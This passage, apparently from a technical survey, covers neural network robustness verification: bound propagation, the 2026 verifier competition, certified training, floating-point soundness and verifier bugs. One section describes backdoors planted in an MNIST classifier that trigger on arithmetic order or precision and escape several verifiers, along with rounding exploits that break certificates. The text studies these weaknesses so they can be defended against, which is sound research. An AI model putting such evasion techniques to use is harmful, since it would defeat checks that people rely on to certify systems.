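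These transformers are also simpler than those used in practice. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use batch normalisation, which is linear after training, instead of the usual layer normalisation. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer instances, which would be surprising for a tool that came tenth overall. The result is hard to check because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, so incorrect "safe" answers would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect results on two other benchmarks.

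All these percentages are for selected instances. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks leave out easy cases, so a verifier may be able to certify a larger share of ordinary test images.

### Memory, and the distance to language models

Back-substitution must keep the network's weights and the matrices of coefficients in memory, usually on a single graphics processor. For $d$ layers of $h$ neurons, this takes roughly $(d + C)h^2$ numbers, where $C$ is the number of coefficient matrices held at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tried to spread this load over two 48 GB processors, using techniques for training large models.

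Their first method divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices across processors. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. But in deeper networks, some hidden-layer bounds would have required constant communication between processors, so the method used interval arithmetic for them instead. The bounds stayed sound but became far looser. On an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons, they moved by up to 792, which makes them useless for certification.

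The second method divides only the weights and reassembles each matrix just before using it. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Neither result helps much with branch and bound, where the weights take up little of the memory. The verifier stores separate slopes for each unstable neuron, each quantity it bounds and each case it processes in parallel. For the six-layer MNIST network, the weights take about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights between two processors slightly increased peak memory use, from 1,537 MB to 1,541 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead.

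This is still far from certifying a language model. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has more than 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. A typical model of that size has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token, so for a text of 1,000 tokens each layer outputs about 4.1 million numbers. A full coefficient matrix between two such layers would have $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ entries and take up 67 terabytes, which is the memory of about 1,400 of the processors that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used. A verifier could process the matrix in slices, but it would still need a backward pass for each of the 4.1 million numbers in every layer whose ranges it tightened. After 32 layers of attention, the bounds would also very likely be too loose to prove anything.

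The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the designers generated reworded versions and drew the smallest box containing their lists of numbers, and the verifier checks the classifier on that box. alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. A proof covers every rewording whose numbers fall in the box, but no others. A counterexample may also be hard to interpret, because it is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence.

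### Neural controllers

Controllers suit these methods better because they often have only a few inputs. The aircraft networks on which Reluplex spent hours have five inputs. In 2026 the three leading tools each settled all 186 instances of the benchmark that uses these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

For a controller, though, the interesting properties concern the whole system that it steers. Let $x$ be the state of a drone, $\pi(x)$ the controller's command, and $f(x, \pi(x))$ the state one time step later. To prove that the drone settles at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

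$$V(f(x, \pi(x))) < V(x).$$

The function $V$ may also be a neural network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that the difference between the two sides is another computation graph, so back-substitution can bound it as it bounds a margin. The condition usually has to hold only where $V(x)$ is below some level $\rho$, but the verifier works on boxes. It therefore checks a weaker property over a larger box, namely that at each point either $V(x)$ exceeds $\rho$ or $V$ falls. On a benchmark of this kind for a simulated drone with six state variables, alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, while the next best tool settled nine.

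Other questions concern a fixed number of steps, such as whether a vehicle can hit an obstacle in the next ten. For these, bounding the controller and the physics separately can give a much looser range than bounding them together. Suppose the state $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the controller outputs $-0.5x$, and the next state is the sum of the two. The true range halves at each step. If a verifier first computes the range of the controller's output, $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and then adds it to the range of $x$, it gets $[-1.5, 1.5]$. After ten steps the computed range reaches about $\pm 58$, while the true one is about $\pm 0.001$. If the verifier instead carries linear functions of $x$ through the whole calculation, it can simplify $x - 0.5x$ to $0.5x$ and get the exact range.

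Real dynamics are seldom linear, so many tools have analysed them separately from the controller. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) encloses each nonlinear part of the dynamics between two linear functions with adjustable slopes, much as alpha-CROWN does for a neuron. It then joins the controller and the dynamics over all time steps into one graph. Its branch-and-bound algorithm, CLIPPER, can split either a neuron or the range of a state variable, and splitting the range tightens every enclosure that depends on that variable.

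### Training a network to be certified

Changing how a network is trained can increase its certified radius more than using a better verifier. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, for example, Wong and Kolter's fast bounds certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0126 for an MNIST network with nine hidden layers after ordinary training, and 0.0208 after training on adversarial examples. Solving a linear program for every neuron, which takes far more computation, raised the ordinarily trained network's radius only to 0.0168.

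Adversarial training makes the network harder to attack but pays no attention to whether a verifier can prove it. Wong and Kolter trained on the bound itself. Ordinary training minimises a loss that is small when the correct class $c$ beats every rival by a wide margin. For the most common loss, cross-entropy, one can write it in terms of the margins $g_j$. If $\gamma_j$ is a margin bound for the ball around a training image, then for every $x$ in the ball

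$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{-g_j(x)}\Big) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{-\gamma_j}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to the input could cause. It depends on the weights through ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can lower it. This pushes the network towards larger margins and towards weights that make the bounds tighter. Training this way produced an MNIST classifier with a proven error below 5.8% for all changes up to 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$. A semidefinite method developed at the same time guaranteed an error of at most 35%, though on a smaller network. When Wong and Kolter used networks of that smaller size, their method gave a lower proven error than the semidefinite method but a higher error on unmodified images.

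Their bound is slow to recompute at every training step. Interval training, the subject of *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, uses the same formula with the interval margin bound, which is much faster to compute. CROWN-IBP, a compromise from 2019, computes the ranges of the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic and then makes a single backward pass from the output. Training starts with this tighter bound and can move gradually to plain intervals.

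### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with interval bounds often produces networks with higher certified accuracy than training with Fast-Lin's or CROWN's bounds. This is surprising because interval bounds are usually much looser on a network with ordinary training, and a tighter bound is closer to the true worst case.

Part of the answer may be that the network adapts to whatever bound it trains on. Interval arithmetic is exact for some patterns of weights, such as the non-negative weights discussed earlier, and gradient descent can move a network closer to such patterns. A bound's looseness at the start of training would then be a poor predictor of its looseness at the end.

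Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, propose two further reasons, both about how easy the loss is to minimise. The first is continuity. CROWN's lower slope jumps between 0 and 1, so a tiny change in the weights can change the bound suddenly. In the earlier example of the margin $\max(0, z) - z$, lowering $u$ from 1.1 to 0.9 dropped CROWN's bound from 0 to $-0.9$, while the interval bound moves smoothly from $-1.1$ to $-0.9$. The interval bound is looser at $u = 1.1$, but its gradient points in a useful direction, whereas the gradient of CROWN's bound does not reflect the jump.

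Continuity can't be the whole explanation, because Fast-Lin's slope $u/(u-l)$ never jumps. The second reason is how strongly and irregularly the bound responds to changes in the weights. The interval bound is piecewise linear in the weights of a single layer when the other layers are fixed. In Fast-Lin, the same weights also affect the ranges of later neurons and therefore their slopes, which are ratios. Back-substitution multiplies many of these slopes together, so a gradient step may produce a bound quite different from the one expected from the gradient.

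If this account is right, smoothing the loss should make tighter bounds as useful for training as intervals. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which evens out jumps and sharp bends. With this smoothing, training with tighter relaxations often produced networks with better certified robustness than training with intervals did. This supports the idea that the difficulty lies in the optimisation rather than in tightness itself, but the averaging requires many more evaluations of a bound that is already slow to compute.

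### What certified training achieves, and what it costs

The strongest recent networks are trained on estimates of the worst-case loss rather than valid bounds on it. One method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the loss from an adversarial attack, which underestimates the worst case, and the loss from interval arithmetic, which overestimates it. The designer can adjust the weighting to choose a point in between. A low average doesn't guarantee robustness, so a verifier has to certify the trained network image by image.

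Ladner and colleagues include six such networks in the 2026 competition. The table shows each network's results on 10,000 test images, with alpha,beta-CROWN allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe.

| Images and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
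|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Certified networks are much less accurate on unaltered images. Good CIFAR-10 classifiers without certification get more than 95% of images right. Protection at a radius of 2/255 lowers that by at least ten percentage points, and protection at 8/255 lowers it by nearly forty, though people hardly notice even a change of 8/255.

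The last column matters for comparing networks. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on one image in seven. If all of those were safe, its true figure would be 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the standard network. So it is unclear which network is more robust, and a designer who picks the one with the higher certified accuracy might just be picking the one that is easier to verify. The competition took ten images from each network, mostly ones where verification had taken more than 100 seconds or had run out of time. alpha,beta-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 images, and no other tool settled more than 33.

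## What can a certificate fail to guarantee?

A certificate is a proof about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network in use rounds its results. The program that issued the certificate may also contain bugs. Even a correct proof covers only one kind of change to one input.

### Rounding can tip a narrow margin

Computers usually work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. In single precision, the most common format for neural networks, $16{,}777{,}216 + 1$ gives $16{,}777{,}216$, because the format can't represent $16{,}777{,}217$. Subtracting $16{,}777{,}216$ then leaves 0, but if the subtraction comes before adding the 1, the result is 1. The value of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms.

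Rounding can make the verifier compute a margin bound slightly above the correct one, and it makes the deployed network's scores differ slightly from those in the proof. Neither error matters if the margin bound is 0.5. But single-precision numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.000001 apart, so if the scores are around 10, a margin bound of 0.0000001 is smaller than the rounding error in a single score.

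Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for certificates that fail because of rounding errors. They dimmed natural images until MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, only just certified them. They then searched around the worst point of each ball for an input where rounding changed the network's classification. They tested 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five implementations of the same convolution, and in 82 of the 320 combinations they found an adversarial example inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified. One fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these. Because the images were chosen to be borderline, the figures don't show how often ordinary certificates fail.

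It was harder to make CROWN issue a false certificate because its bounds are loose. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, where its slack was much larger than the tiny true margin. This protection disappears when no neuron is unstable, because the bound is then exact. Jia and Rinard built such a network with a very small margin. CROWN certified it, and they found adversarial examples on all five implementations. Verifiers that tighten the bound by splitting neurons also lose some of this accidental protection.

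### Outward rounding and safety margins

Verifiers usually account for rounding error by outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The computed range then always contains the exact real-number result, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that it may not contain the deployed network's result. The range is guaranteed to contain that result only if the verifier adds the terms in the same order as the network, using the same precision and rounding rules. The order can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

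Szász and colleagues planted backdoors in an MNIST classifier that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic. On a graphics processor, one altered network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. All eight verifiers they tested, including beta-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly, detected this backdoor. But all eight missed a backdoor that responds to precision and another that responds to a few rare orders of addition. The rare-order backdoor never became active in the environments they tried. These attacks require control over the weights, so they matter most to someone certifying a network from an untrusted source.

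A safety margin is another option. The verifier could require the margin bound to exceed a threshold above zero, or certify a slightly larger ball than necessary. Jia and Rinard warn that neither gives a guarantee by itself, since multiplying a network's scores by ten million also multiplies their rounding errors. The threshold has to come from an analysis of the network. For a sum of $n$ products, a standard result of numerical analysis bounds the error for every order of addition, provided no number becomes too large or too small for the format:

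$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \;\le\; \frac{nu}{1 - nu} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i a_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24} \text{ in single precision.}$$

If a neuron adds up 1,024 products whose absolute values total 100, the formula allows for an error of about 0.006. The verifier must make this allowance at every neuron, and later weights can amplify it, so the margin bound becomes looser and the certified radius smaller. The formula also assumes that the network computes the sum directly. Some fast convolution algorithms rearrange the calculation and need a separate analysis. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend specifying the implementations for which a sound verifier's results hold.

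One could instead restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding to the nearest allowed value removes the implementation's error completely, but the network is then limited to these coarse values.

The need for speed can also work against floating-point soundness. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim that the tool is floating-point sound on ordinary processors. The developers entered it in the 2026 competition, where it came third, on a machine with a graphics processor.

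### Verifiers with bugs

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error. Such errors are hard to notice because, if nobody can find a counterexample to a property the tool claims to have proved, the tool may be better than its rivals or it may have a bug. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

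One benchmark for verifiers contains instances with known counterexamples that attacks struggle to find. To build it, researchers picked a random point in the ball around each chosen input and trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network answer correctly elsewhere in the ball. They then discarded every instance where a stronger attack found a counterexample. This left 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which they mixed with ordinary instances so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. A verifier that claims to have proved any of the 206 false properties has a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in the established verifiers alpha,beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

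Another way to know the right answer in advance is to turn logic puzzles into networks, as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. The 2026 competition included 100 such networks, half built from solvable puzzles and half from unsolvable ones. Four tools, including alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly. This is reassuring, but these networks have one hidden layer and only ReLUs, so they wouldn't reveal a mistake in the rules for softmax, for example.

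### How the competition treats borderline cases

In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

Before 2026, the organisers allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, since a property may hold on the original ball and fail on a slightly larger one. Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance for inputs for this reason. They run the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of one software library.

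| Submitted counterexample | Points | Can it refute another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Input allowed, output violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Input allowed, output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001 | 10 | No |
| Anything else | −150 | No |

The middle row covers cases where a tool and the reference software round differently near the boundary. The organisers acknowledge that the reference run also uses finite precision, so some verdicts could change with another version of the software. The rule makes the verdicts reproducible, but it doesn't establish what the network would output in exact arithmetic.

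The penalties include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so their total is not a count of false proofs. Agate, a newcomer, received 955 penalties, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. alpha,beta-CROWN received only one, on an instance whose true answer is still listed as unknown. That penalty was presumably for a counterexample that failed the check, because only a valid counterexample can refute a proof, which would have settled the answer.

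A tool can also avoid a penalty without having proved its answer. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and may answer "safe" when it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. It reported 204 properties as true in the main track, including 115 on the aircraft networks, and received only two penalties in total.

### Proofs that another program can check

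Users wouldn't have to trust a verifier if it produced a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. Bounds from back-substitution are well suited to this because they are valid for any allowed slopes and multipliers, so the checker wouldn't have to repeat the search for good values. It would recompute the bounds from the recorded values, using outward rounding, and confirm that the cases together cover the whole ball. But the proof could be very long, because a hard property may require hundreds of thousands of cases.

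Some verifiers already produce checkable proofs, but Zhou, Shen and colleagues note that the method they discuss is tied to one verifier and can't check most others. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. One can also prove that the verifier's code is correct, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites an earlier robustness certifier that was formally verified. Either approach guards against bugs in the verifier, but the deployed network may still round differently from the network in the proof.

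### What lies outside the ball

Even a perfect certificate doesn't show that the network's answer is right. A network that answers "seven" for every image is robust at every radius. This is why certified accuracy excludes misclassified images, even if their certificates are valid. Certified accuracy is measured on test images, so it only suggests how often new images from the same source could be certified. A guarantee for a particular new image requires running the verifier on that image, and the correct label may still be unknown.

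What a certificate covers also depends on the norm. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate of radius 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 but doesn't cover a change of 0.2 to a single pixel. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel or rotating it slightly can turn black pixels white along a sharp edge, a change of 1 in $\ell_\infty$, although a person would hardly notice.

To certify such changes, one has to model them. One competition benchmark places a second network in front of an MNIST classifier to generate slanted versions of a digit from a few numbers. The verifier bounds the two networks together over a range of these numbers. alpha,beta-CROWN settled all 72 instances, proving 64 of them. The proofs cover the images that the generator produces, which may not include every realistic slant. Another benchmark models camera movement by computing the lowest and highest value that each pixel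 takes as the camera moves. These ranges also allow many images that no camera position would produce, and the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

The argument for norm balls is that they set a minimum standard anyone can test. The definition is precise, it needs no model of cameras or attackers, and a counterexample is easy to check. If a change too small to see can alter a network's prediction, the network has a defect, whatever other requirements it must meet. This argument applies only to small radii. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, every MNIST digit can become the same uniform grey, so no classifier can label both a three and an eight correctly and be robust around both at that radius.

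Randomized smoothing scales to much larger networks than bound propagation, but it gives a different kind of guarantee. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original network chooses most often. If that class has probability at least $p > 1/2$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the new classifier's answer can't change within an $\ell_2$ radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. The method only has to run the network, so the radius doesn't depend on the number of layers or how loose their bounds would be. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the smoothed classifier needs many runs for each answer. Since $p$ has to be estimated from samples,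 the certificate also holds only with high probability, such as 99.9%. The guarantee is weak when converted to $\ell_\infty$. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 input numbers, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 covers an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 0.003, less than one step of an 8-bit pixel.
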